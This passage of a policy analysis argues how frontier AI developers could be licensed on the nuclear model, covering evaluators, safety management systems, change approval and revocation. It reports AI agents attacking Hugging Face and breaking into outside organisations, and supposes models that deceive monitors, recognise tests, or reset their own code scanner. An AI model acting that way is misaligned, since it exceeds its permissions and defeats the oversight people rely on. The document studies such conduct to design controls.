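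Non-profits share some of this problem. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for testing, as NDTV notes. It also needs the companies' goodwill to be let in. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and the company would not have to explain why.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, although the government could refuse or withdraw an evaluator's licence. Rep. Trahan's office says Congress would also get a yearly report on whether evaluators remain independent of the AI industry. That report would record capture after it had happened, whereas the NRC's arrangement prevents more of it. Plant owners fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, but the NRC decides who inspects them and limits how long a resident inspector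 may stay at one plant. An AI licence could easily copy this by having developers pay a fee to the licensing body, which would assign the evaluators.

Making inspectors public employees does not remove the danger. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that staff had made the decision largely to spare the owner expense. When the plant did shut down, workers found the hole in the lid. The officials had taken no money from the company, but they had come to see the cost of a shutdown as the company saw it. AI regulators will face the same temptation when a delay could make a developer lose its lead.

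### Too few inspectors

In 2026 a single non-profit, METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack and assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It also placed six people inside Anthropic and agreed to two assessments at OpenAI. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations. Every frontier developer will turn to the same few groups to meet the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors.

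The Hugging Face inquiry shows how a shortage of time and people can limit an inspection. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. The agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so to read them all in six days, each of the three would have had to get through almost 3,900 a day. The team relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and acknowledged that these agents' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that they often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

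Inspectors need AI assistance to read the logs, and that assistance will improve. But if the assistant comes from the developer under inspection, it may share the faults the inspectors are looking for.

A government-run inspection service may not need many staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would send models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. The paper suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. A team the size of METR's at each of the five would need 30 people in total. Allowing for rotation and specialists, the service might need 100, compared with the NRC's staff of well over 2,000. But each inspector could earn several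 times a government salary at the company they inspect. The institute also warns that the framework would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little force if the agency were understaffed.

### A foreign inspector and military work

An international licence would add inspectors from other countries, or from a treaty body that employs their nationals. Governments have reason to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership's communications. A foreign evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic would be very useful to any intelligence service, and some would try to recruit one.

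Military work makes the problem much harder. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The nuclear regime mostly excludes military work. When the United States accepted the Additional Protocol, it excluded access to activities of direct national security significance. Civilian reactors can still be inspected separately because weapons work usually happens in a different building with different material. But a military AI model may share its weights, data centre and engineers with the version sold to the public.

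An exclusion for military computing would also leave a large gap in the accounts. In the example of 50,000 chips, a government that reserved a fifth of the cluster for work inspectors could not see would have 8 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in under five months. The treaty body could cap the excluded share or require the excluded work to run on chips that cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model, but it would have to check either limit without looking at the work.

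The most plausible arrangement gives the two kinds of inspector different jobs. National evaluators with security clearances would work inside the company and see the models, the logs and the military uses. Treaty inspectors would count chips, check compute records and compare fingerprints of model weights, tasks that suit managed access. They could also watch the national evaluators work on civilian models and choose some of the tests.

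Treaty inspectors limited in this way could catch a government that hid a training run if the run used chips they knew about, but they could not easily tell whether a government's evaluators had become too lenient with a favoured domestic developer. They would need to read the evaluators' findings to judge that, and a government might refuse to share any that touched on military use. The agreement would have to settle in advance what the licensing body may conclude from a refusal.

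## The safety management system and changes to approved practice

Inspectors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may be poor. A licence therefore also needs a condition on how the company finds hazards, chooses controls and corrects the ones that fail. Regulators of airlines and nuclear plants call these processes a safety management system.

### The four parts of the system

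The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for air travel, gathered its requirements for safety management systems in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention in 2013. An appendix to the annex sets out a framework with four components. Under safety policy, an airline names an accountable executive, who answers for safety even when delegating the work. Under risk management, staff look for hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and bring in controls. Under safety assurance, the airline checks whether the controls work and whether a planned change would weaken them. Under safety promotion, it trains staff and shares lessons.

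Suppose an airline's pilots report that they keep arriving too high and too fast at one airport. The safety office estimates how likely this is to end with an aircraft running off the runway, and the airline changes its approach procedure. Over the following months, the airline checks flight data to see whether the change has worked and tells its crews what it found. If the approaches have not improved, it tries something else. The airline can do all of this without any rule about that airport.

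The IAEA's equivalent for nuclear sites is GSR Part 2, its 2016 standard on leadership and management for safety. It is firmer about conflicts between safety and output. Managers must handle safety, security and cost in one system, so that no other goal overrides safety, and must arrange an independent review before any decision that matters for safety. They must also watch for the combined effect of many small changes. Regulators use such standards in licensing. After three years of discussions, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, assessed how the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station was organised, partly against the previous version of the standard, GS-R-3.

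A rule deals with a hazard the regulator already knows about. For example, a rule requiring two people to approve access to model weights does not cover a new internal tool that reaches the weights by another route. Under a safety management system, someone must find out what the tool can access before the company starts using it.

A bad safety management system is harder for an inspector to see than a broken rule, because its paperwork may be excellent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident, which found that formal compliance had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, which had defences against waves of about 6 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and had built no new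 defences when the tsunami came in March 2011. The paper recommends that AI developers document their decisions about such trade-offs, with reasons. A licence could require this, and a record showing that a developer knew of a hazard and did not act on it would be useful evidence in a revocation case.

### How developers' frameworks compare

Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, notes that these frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws therefore have much the same strengths and gaps as the companies' frameworks.

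| Part of the system | What frameworks and state laws contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Internal governance rules; Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer | A single executive who answers by law for the whole system |
| Risk management | Capability thresholds, tests and matching safeguards | A duty to look for hazards beyond a short list of catastrophes |
| Assurance | Yearly reviews; some outside review; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Regular measures of whether controls work; approval of changes |
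| Promotion | Protection for whistleblowers and notices of their rights | Required safety training; a way to pass lessons between companies |

Risk management is the best developed part, because the frameworks were first written to decide when a model becomes too dangerous to train or release. Safety promotion is the weakest. Whistleblower protection helps employees who have already decided that something is badly wrong, whereas aviation training aims to get ordinary staff to report minor oddities early. Companies may well train their staff without publishing the fact, but outsiders cannot then hold them to it.

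California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, explain how it uses recognised standards, and review the framework at least once a year. It does not require an outside audit. From January 2028, Illinois will require frameworks on much the same subjects and a yearly independent audit. According to National Law Review, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and can be fined for departing from its own framework.

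The Illinois auditor would do some of what aviation calls assurance, and the fines give a published framework some force. But the auditor would measure the company against standards the company had chosen itself.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 has the same difficulty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

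CNA (2026) reported that the White House and the companies set dates for this work on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee.

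These milestones would build a good part of an assurance system in four months, much faster than Illinois. Oddly, though, the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. One company's auditor might test its controls by attacking them while another's only read the documents describing them, and both companies could report a successful audit.

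American courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard of care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats carried one. A radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. A licensing body could likewise treat the accord's standards as evidence of what companies can easily do, without accepting that they are enough.

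### Anthropic changes its rules

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review.

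According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

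The argument for the change is serious. If one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the lead passes to companies that may be less careful, and the pause may make nobody safer. An international licence would address this problem by binding every competitor that reached the same point, unless an important rival was outside the agreement.

No public authority had to agree to Anthropic's change, whether or not the company was right to make it. State law would not have prevented the change even if the pledge had been part of a framework published under that law. California and Illinois let a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar clause. It treats a significant change in how a company manages catastrophic risk as a "material modification", which would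 surely include dropping a pledge to pause, but the company would only have to explain the change within 30 days of making it. The bill's regulator could do more by writing a duty to pause into its minimum requirements for frameworks.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. The changelog in version 3.4, dated 8 July, lists four further versions in the 19 weeks after version 3.0, the first after only 37 days. Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In April Anthropic also announced that it had met two goals on its safety roadmap. It replaced one of them, to launch a set of ambitious research projects, with more detailed goals. This is a sensible way to run a research programme but a poor basis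 for a licence condition, because the company sets the goal, decides when it has met it and chooses the next one.

### Limits that the company cannot change alone

A reactor's owner also drafts the limits on how it may be operated. The NRC's rule, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires an applicant to derive proposed specifications from its safety analysis and submit them with its application. The specifications become part of the licence when the NRC issues it. For example, a licence amendment published by the NRC incorporates one plant's specifications in its licence and requires the owner to follow them. An owner who wants a looser limit must apply for an amendment and keep to the old limit until the NRC agrees.

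The specifications include the safety limits that force a shutdown, but most of their daily effect comes from "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum equipment performance needed for safe operation. They cover, for example, instruments that detect leaks in the reactor's cooling system and equipment that operating experience has shown to be important for public safety. If the plant falls below a limiting condition, the owner must, within a set time, shut down the reactor or take the action the specifications prescribe.

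At one plant, the NRC's specifications give the owner seven days to repair a failed emergency diesel generator, which would supply power if the grid failed. Within the first 24 hours, the owner must also test the remaining generator or establish that it does not have the same fault. Under another NRC document, the owner has one hour to restore a certain seal inside the containment building if it fails. If the seal is still not restored, the reactor must be in hot standby, with the nuclear reaction stopped, within the next 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36. For faults that the specifications did not cover, a 1980 NRC standard allowed 1 hour to reach hot standby, 6 more to reach hot shutdown and 30 more to reach cold shutdown.

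With these limits, the regulator and the company settle the response before anything goes wrong, when neither knows what a shutdown would cost when the time comes. The company only has to agree that the generator has been out of service for seven days, not that the plant is dangerous. The NRC can still choose not to enforce a deadline if shutting down would do more harm than continuing to operate.

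An AI licence could have limiting conditions for the systems that watch and contain models. It might require a monitor to be running whenever internal AI agents can reach the internet. If the monitor failed, the company would have one hour to restore it and another hour to cut off the agents' internet access. Another condition could limit how long serious alerts can go unread. The first limits would be guesses, whereas the repair times allowed under nuclear licences draw on decades of data about equipment and repairs. But a company can comply with a rough limit and later argue for a better one, and an inspector can check compliance from the logs.

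Anthropic's original pledge was like a limiting condition because it required a specific response if a safeguard was missing, but Anthropic could amend it alone. If the pledge had been in a licence, Anthropic could have put its argument about competitors to the licensing body, but would have had to keep the pledge until the body decided.

### Which changes need approval

A reactor's owner makes too many changes for the NRC to approve each one. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, therefore lets the owner alter the plant or its procedures without permission unless the change would require new technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. To apply the criteria, the owner compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered.

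Suppose a licensed AI developer uses an agent to write code for its training system, and an engineer approves each piece of code before it takes effect. The company now wants the agent to approve its own code overnight. This counts as a change because it removes a step that the company's safety analysis relied on. If the licence itself required human approval, the company would need an amendment. Otherwise, it would work through the criteria.

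| A reactor change needs approval if it would: | The AI agent approves its own code | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the frequency of a known accident more than minimally | Dangerous code reaches the training system more often | Yes |
| Raise the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions more than minimally | The agent could alter the code that keeps the logs | Yes, unless that code is locked |
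| Make a known accident's consequences more than minimally worse | Bad code could run all night before anyone saw it | Probably |
| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | If the automatic scanner fails, no engineer checks the code | Yes |
| Make a different type of accident possible | An agent could change how its successor is trained, with no human agreeing | Yes, if the analysis assumed human approval |
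| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | The agent could reset the scanner so that it passes everything, when the analysis considered only a scanner that stops | Yes, if the agent can reach the scanner |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The nearest equivalent, a cap on outgoing data, stays the same | No |
| Depart from the approved method of analysis | The company might use an AI judge in place of human testers | Only if it did so |

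To apply the first criterion, suppose the agent submits 1,000 pieces of code a week, of which two are dangerous. The scanner catches one, and engineers catch nine in ten of those it misses. Removing the engineers would let dangerous code through about once a week instead of once in ten weeks. This is a tenfold increase, whereas industry guidance that the NRC accepts generally treats an increase in accident frequency of less than 10% as minimal.

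The company would need approval, because a single "yes" is enough to require it. Letting the agent read an internal copy of public documentation would probably meet none of the criteria, so the company could go ahead after writing down why.

The NRC can grant a reactor owner's licence amendment before holding any hearing that opponents have requested if the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident or significantly reduce a margin of safety (FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*). The AI company's change would probably fail this test too, so opponents could have their hearing first.

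By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would not treat new permissions for an internal agent as a "substantial modification" to a model. The bill defines that as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, and deployment means making it available to a third party. The new permissions might appear in the company's next quarterly summary on internal use or in an outside evaluator's next assessment, but by then the agent could have been approving its own code for months.

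### Weaknesses of the nuclear test

The company applies section 50.59 itself, and inspectors usually review its reasoning afterwards. Southern California Edison relied partly on this section when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, and did not seek approval for the whole redesign. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. Neither reactor ran again, and the company retired the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's staff had missed chances to question the company's evaluation. An AI regulator with few experts could easily miss a similar change.

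Small changes can also add up. The test compares each change with the company's latest safety analysis, which already includes earlier changes, so the baseline moves. Eight successive changes that each raised the frequency of an accident by 9% would nearly double it, though each one would count as minimal. An AI licence should also keep the original analysis as a fixed baseline and require approval when the total increase since then becomes more than minimal.

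The test also depends on how specific the developer's safety analysis is. A developer that described possible accidents in broad terms, such as "loss of control", could argue that almost no accident was of a different type. The licensing body would have to require descriptions of specific accidents, such as an agent copying weights to an outside server or altering its successor's training.

Reactor owners must report the changes they make without prior approval at least every 24 months, which is longer than the life of many AI models. AI developers would need to report more often, perhaps monthly, and an inspector on site could read the written evaluations as the company completed them. To avoid sending every new model through the full process, the licensing body could approve a set of permissions in advance, along with the tests that a model must pass to receive them. A new model that passed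 the same tests could take over an old model's permissions. It would need fresh approval if it required more permissions or if the tests no longer worked on it.

### Losing the people who keep the system running

A developer can also weaken its safety system by moving or dismissing the people who run it, even if its models and procedures stay the same. In Britain, Condition 36 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the company to maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation, and to control any change in its organisation that may affect safety. The company must grade such changes by their importance for safety and document why each is safe. The condition, reproduced in ONR's *LC 36*, also lets the regulator order the company to halt a reorganisation, which the company may not resume without consent. Breach of a licence condition is a criminal offence, according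 to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* by HSE, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR.

The company first works out a "nuclear baseline", the posts and skills it needs to operate safely, and measures proposed changes against it. ONR's inspectors look for "salami slicing", in which a company makes a large cut as a series of small ones. They check changes to the board as well as to the workforce, and whether the people in post can do their jobs. A company that uses contractors must keep enough expertise of its own to supervise them. Inspectors do not normally audit the company's finances, but they watch for signs that money is short, such as delayed maintenance and vacancies that stay open.

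OpenAI's history gives an example of what such a condition might cover. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Under a version of condition 36, the team and its computing budget could have been part of OpenAI's baseline. In that case, inspectors would have dealt with a shortage of computing power, OpenAI would have had to justify breaking up the team before doing so, and the regulator could have halted the reorganisation.

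No licence could have made the two leaders stay, and a regulator that blocked every reorganisation would soon be running the company. A baseline is also harder to set for an AI developer than for a nuclear site, where the jobs and their qualifications are well known. AI companies are still working out what a safety team should do, so a rule that fixed the team's size could preserve the wrong team. The baseline could instead list functions that somebody competent must perform, such as reviewing alerts from internal agents or deciding whether to stop a training run. It could also limit how long each function may go unfilled, as the technical specifications do for a diesel generator that is out of service. If nobody qualified had been available to review alerts for a week, the company would have to withdraw the agents' permissions until it found someone.

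## Grounds for revoking a licence, and the procedure

A licence condition has real force only if a company that breaks it can lose its licence, so the law has to state the grounds for revocation and what the regulator must do first. In American nuclear law, the grounds are in section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. § 2236).

### The grounds in the Atomic Energy Act

The NRC can revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application, or in a later statement of fact the agency required. A statement is material if it could influence the regulator's decision. In the 1970s the NRC fined a Virginia utility over what it had told the agency about a geological fault at its North Anna site. A federal appeals court agreed in 1978 that an omission can count as a false statement, and that the company need not have known the statement was false. The same rule would cover an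 AI developer that reported its model's poor score on a bioweapons knowledge test but omitted that the testers never tried to bypass the model's refusals.

The NRC can also revoke a licence because of facts that would have justified refusing it, however they come to light and even if the company did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer wins its licence with an honest safety case that relies on certain tests. A year later, researchers show that its models recognise those tests and behave differently in them. The licensing body would no longer grant the licence on the same evidence.

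Another ground is failing to run the plant as the licence and technical specifications require. A developer would meet this ground if it continued a training run to 5 × 10^26 operations under a licence that allowed 3 × 10^26, or left its agents connected to the internet for a week after their monitor failed.

The broadest ground is a breach of the Act or any NRC regulation. For an AI developer, this would include turning away an inspector or reporting an incident late. OpenAI reported its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal at least ten days after learning of it, which would have broken any 72-hour rule that covered the event.

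The Act allows but does not require the NRC to revoke a licence on this ground, which, read literally, covers even a form filed a day late. The agency's enforcement policy grades violations by severity, and an AI statute that copied section 186 would need a similar scale so that companies knew which breaches put their licence at risk.

### The record of nuclear revocations

The NRC appears never to have revoked a commercial power reactor's operating licence for cause, although the United States has licensed well over 100 such reactors. The NRC has revoked the licences of smaller licence holders, such as firms that inspect welds with radioactive sources. Owners of troubled reactors have generally fixed the faults or closed the plants themselves, often while a temporary order kept the reactor shut.

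The Davis-Besse case suggests that this record may reflect the NRC's reluctance to revoke licences, though the threat of revocation could also work so well that the NRC never has to carry it out. In 2002, workers at the Ohio plant found a hole in the reactor lid. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, the owner admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about their inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million. The plant kept its licence despite this material false statement about a serious danger.

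Regulators also hesitate to revoke a nuclear plant's licence because other people depend on the plant. Under section 188 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can take over a plant whose licence it has revoked and run it for as long as the public needs it, paying the owner for its use. A licensing body for AI would need a similar power if hospitals or banks had built their systems on a developer's models, because otherwise the most widely used developers' licences would be the hardest to revoke.

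### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Japan has a current case of false statements to a nuclear regulator. Chubu Electric shut down its Hamaoka plant in 2011 at the government's request, because the site lies in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake. In 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart two reactors under stricter rules, and had to calculate the strongest shaking the reactors might face.

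Chubu told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. But its staff first chose the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It could not judge the other 17 because too little material survived, according to 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

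The regulator's experts missed the deception and broadly approved the earthquake estimate in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The regulator began investigating in February 2025, after a whistleblower contacted it (AP, 2026).

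The consequences have been severe but have not so far included revocation. The regulator scrapped its review in January 2026. In July it announced that Chubu had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). In September Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The company expects a loss of 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026).

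The industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. A week earlier, the ministry had offered the company a chance to defend itself, which Chubu declined the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力への業務改善命令、経産省が電取委に意見照会 同社は弁明せず 浜岡の地震動不正* (2026). On 1 December, 张 relayed Japanese press reports that the nuclear regulator's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was expected by the end of the year.

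Hamaoka's reactors had been idle for 15 years, so revoking their licences would have removed no immediate danger, and the regulator could stop the restart by ending its review. An AI licensing body would rarely be in that position, because a developer that had lied would probably be training and selling models at the time.

An AI developer could easily use the same trick. Test results vary from run to run, so a company could run a dangerous-capability test 200 times, choose a reassuring result and pick 19 others that made it look typical. A licence could require the company to declare in advance how many runs it will do, and to keep every result. It should also make missing records a breach in itself, because otherwise a company under suspicion would do better to destroy its records.

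### Notice and a second chance

Section 186 requires the NRC to follow a general rule for American agencies, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces. Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing what facts may justify revocation, and give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The NRC repeats the rule in its regulations on licences for radioactive materials.

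A second chance makes sense when the company can undo the breach. If its staff have let safety alerts pile up unread, giving it a month to clear them and hire more reviewers would do the public little harm. But a company that exceeded its limit on training compute could promise to obey next time and keep the more powerful model. A licence could prevent this by requiring the company to give up whatever it gained from the breach before it counts as compliant.

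The agency can skip the warning if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC treats both deliberate wrongdoing and careless disregard as wilful. The staff at Hamaoka would plainly have met that test. The test is harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to. A regulator would have to ask whether managers knew their agents had done similar things before and left them running with the same access. A written warning after a first incident would make it much easier to call a second one wilful.

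The public safety exception is broad, and an AI regulator would probably rely on it often, but it removes only the warning requirement. Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must still hold a hearing if anyone whose interest the revocation may affect asks for one. In an AI case, that could include data centre owners and business customers as well as the developer, and hearing their arguments could take months. In the meantime, the regulator would need a temporary order to stop the developer's work.

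### Who has to prove what

American administrative law puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, which in a revocation hearing is the agency. It must usually show that the facts are more likely true than not. At the NRC, a panel of administrative judges hears the evidence, the commissioners can review its decision, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. The court checks whether the evidence reasonably supports the findings. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. Judges with no training in machine learning could therefore make the final decision on what a ground such as "unacceptable risk" means.

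This burden is heavy for an AI regulator because the company holds most of the evidence. Suppose inspectors suspect that a model is deceiving its monitors, and the company's experts offer an innocent explanation of the same logs. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company keeps its licence. A statute could shift part of the burden by letting the regulator demand a new safety case at any time and revoke the licence if the company fails to produce a convincing one. The regulator would then have to prove only that the company's argument is flawed.

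Members of the public can petition the NRC to revoke a licence, but courts generally will not review a refusal. An agency that is too lenient therefore faces less legal risk than one that is too strict.

### Grounds in the AI proposals

Under the scheme in ControlAI's brief, a developer could lose its licences for breaking one of the prohibitions on dangerous capabilities. These cover what a system can do as well as what it has done, so a developer would be in breach if its model could escape its environment, even if the model had never tried. The regulator could also object to access that the developer had authorised, if it judged that access too extensive to be safe. Developers often discover capabilities only after training, so a careful company could break a prohibition without knowing it. The brief is a short outline and does not mention notice, a chance to correct the problem or a standard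 of proof. It would be sensible to let a developer keep its licences if it found the capability itself, reported it promptly and shut the model down.

The most detailed list of grounds for revocation applies to evaluators. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an independent verification organisation's licence. Most have an obvious counterpart for developers.

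| Finding about the evaluator | Is the evaluator at fault? | Counterpart for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Usually | A misleading safety case |
| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | Yes | Ignoring its own safety framework |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Not necessarily | A new owner whom the regulator would have refused |
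| Models it verified do not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | Presumed, unless it proves otherwise | A released model turns out to be too dangerous |
| New technology makes its methods obsolete | No | Its controls no longer work on its newest models |
| It fails to meet its legal duties | Yes | Late incident notices, or obstructing inspectors |

Where the finding concerned unsafe models, the evaluator could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making the fix. Evaluators would therefore have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

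Section 186 lets the NRC decide whether to revoke a licence, whereas the bill would make revocation automatic after any of these findings. That would protect the regulator from lobbying after it had made a finding, but it might also make officials reluctant to make one. There are so few competent evaluators that revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. The bill is also lopsided, since an evaluator could lose its licence over a dangerous model, but the company that built the model would not need a licence.

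The accounts published when Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act do not make clear when the regulator could withdraw a model's approval. The regulator would need that power, because some faults become apparent only when millions of people use a model.

### Revocation without fault

A company can meet every condition of its licence and still become more dangerous. Its new models may be able to defeat safeguards that were adequate when the licensing body approved them, or cheaper attack tools may allow more people to steal its model weights. If the licensing body could act only on misconduct, it could not respond to either risk until the company did something wrong.

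American nuclear law allows for this in two ways. Section 186 permits revocation on facts that would have justified refusing the licence. Section 187 applies later laws and rules to existing licences, so an owner that cannot meet them is in breach even though the plant has not changed.

German law separates fault from danger more clearly. The authorities may revoke a nuclear licence for serious or repeated breaches, but they must revoke it if the plant poses a considerable danger that new licence conditions cannot remove within a reasonable time. The state owes compensation unless the holder's conduct caused the revocation or the danger arose in the plant itself.

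Germany also had to compensate nuclear plant owners who had broken no licence condition. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its parliament ended the operating rights of eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine. The constitutional court upheld most of the law in 2016 but ruled that it left some losses without fair compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

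The German distinction would suit an AI licence. If a developer could no longer control its own models, the public should not have to compensate it for being stopped, but a safe developer that a government closed because of a change in policy would have a fair claim.

A serious drawback of no-fault grounds is that a company can lose its licence over a problem it honestly discovered. A developer that found its model deceiving testers would have a reason to stop looking. Requiring the regulator to try new conditions before revoking the licence, as in Germany, would reduce the problem. A developer that reported the danger itself could also get more time to deal with it.

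### Letting a licence expire

A regulator can avoid much of the difficulty of revocation by granting licences for a fixed term. A company applying for renewal has to prove that it meets the requirements. If the evidence about its models is evenly balanced, the company would lose its licence at renewal, even though it would keep it in a revocation hearing.

The owner of Yankee Rowe, a reactor in Massachusetts, volunteered to be among the first to seek licence renewal. The preparations drew attention to whether decades of radiation had made the reactor vessel brittle. The owner shut the plant down in 1991, without the NRC having to prove the vessel unsafe, and decided the next year not to reopen it because proving the vessel safe would have cost too much.

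Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force past its expiry date until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied in time. The licence for Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, reached its expiry date in September 2013 while New York State was opposing its renewal. The reactor ran for another five years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the licence, by which time the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant early.

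Five years of automatic extension would cover several generations of AI models. Congress could exempt AI licences from the rule, or extend the old licence only for models the company already had. Under Rep. Jayapal's ten-year charter, a company would rarely have to justify keeping its licence. But if a licence lasted only two years and a review took 18 months, the company would have to reapply after six months, and the regulator would do little except process renewals.

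### Constitutional limits in the United States

The main constitutional question is whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers building AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They draw on the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, in which a researcher challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his software as speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, so he has an interest in finding such restrictions lawful. But he and Mark identify serious obstacles, and expect the courts to resist attempts to classify AI research as secret.

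Even if courts treated model development as speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a permit system with enough procedural safeguards. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, obtain a prompt court ruling and bear the burden of proof. The Court has since been less strict with ordinary business licences. But if it applied the 1965 rules in full, a scheme that made developers prove their case at every renewal would be at risk of being struck down.

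Due process is a smaller obstacle. If the government may withdraw a licence only for stated reasons, the licence is an entitlement, and the government must give notice and a fair hearing before taking it away. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a statute could provide that a licence to train one model gives no right to train the next, and that nobody has a right to renewal.

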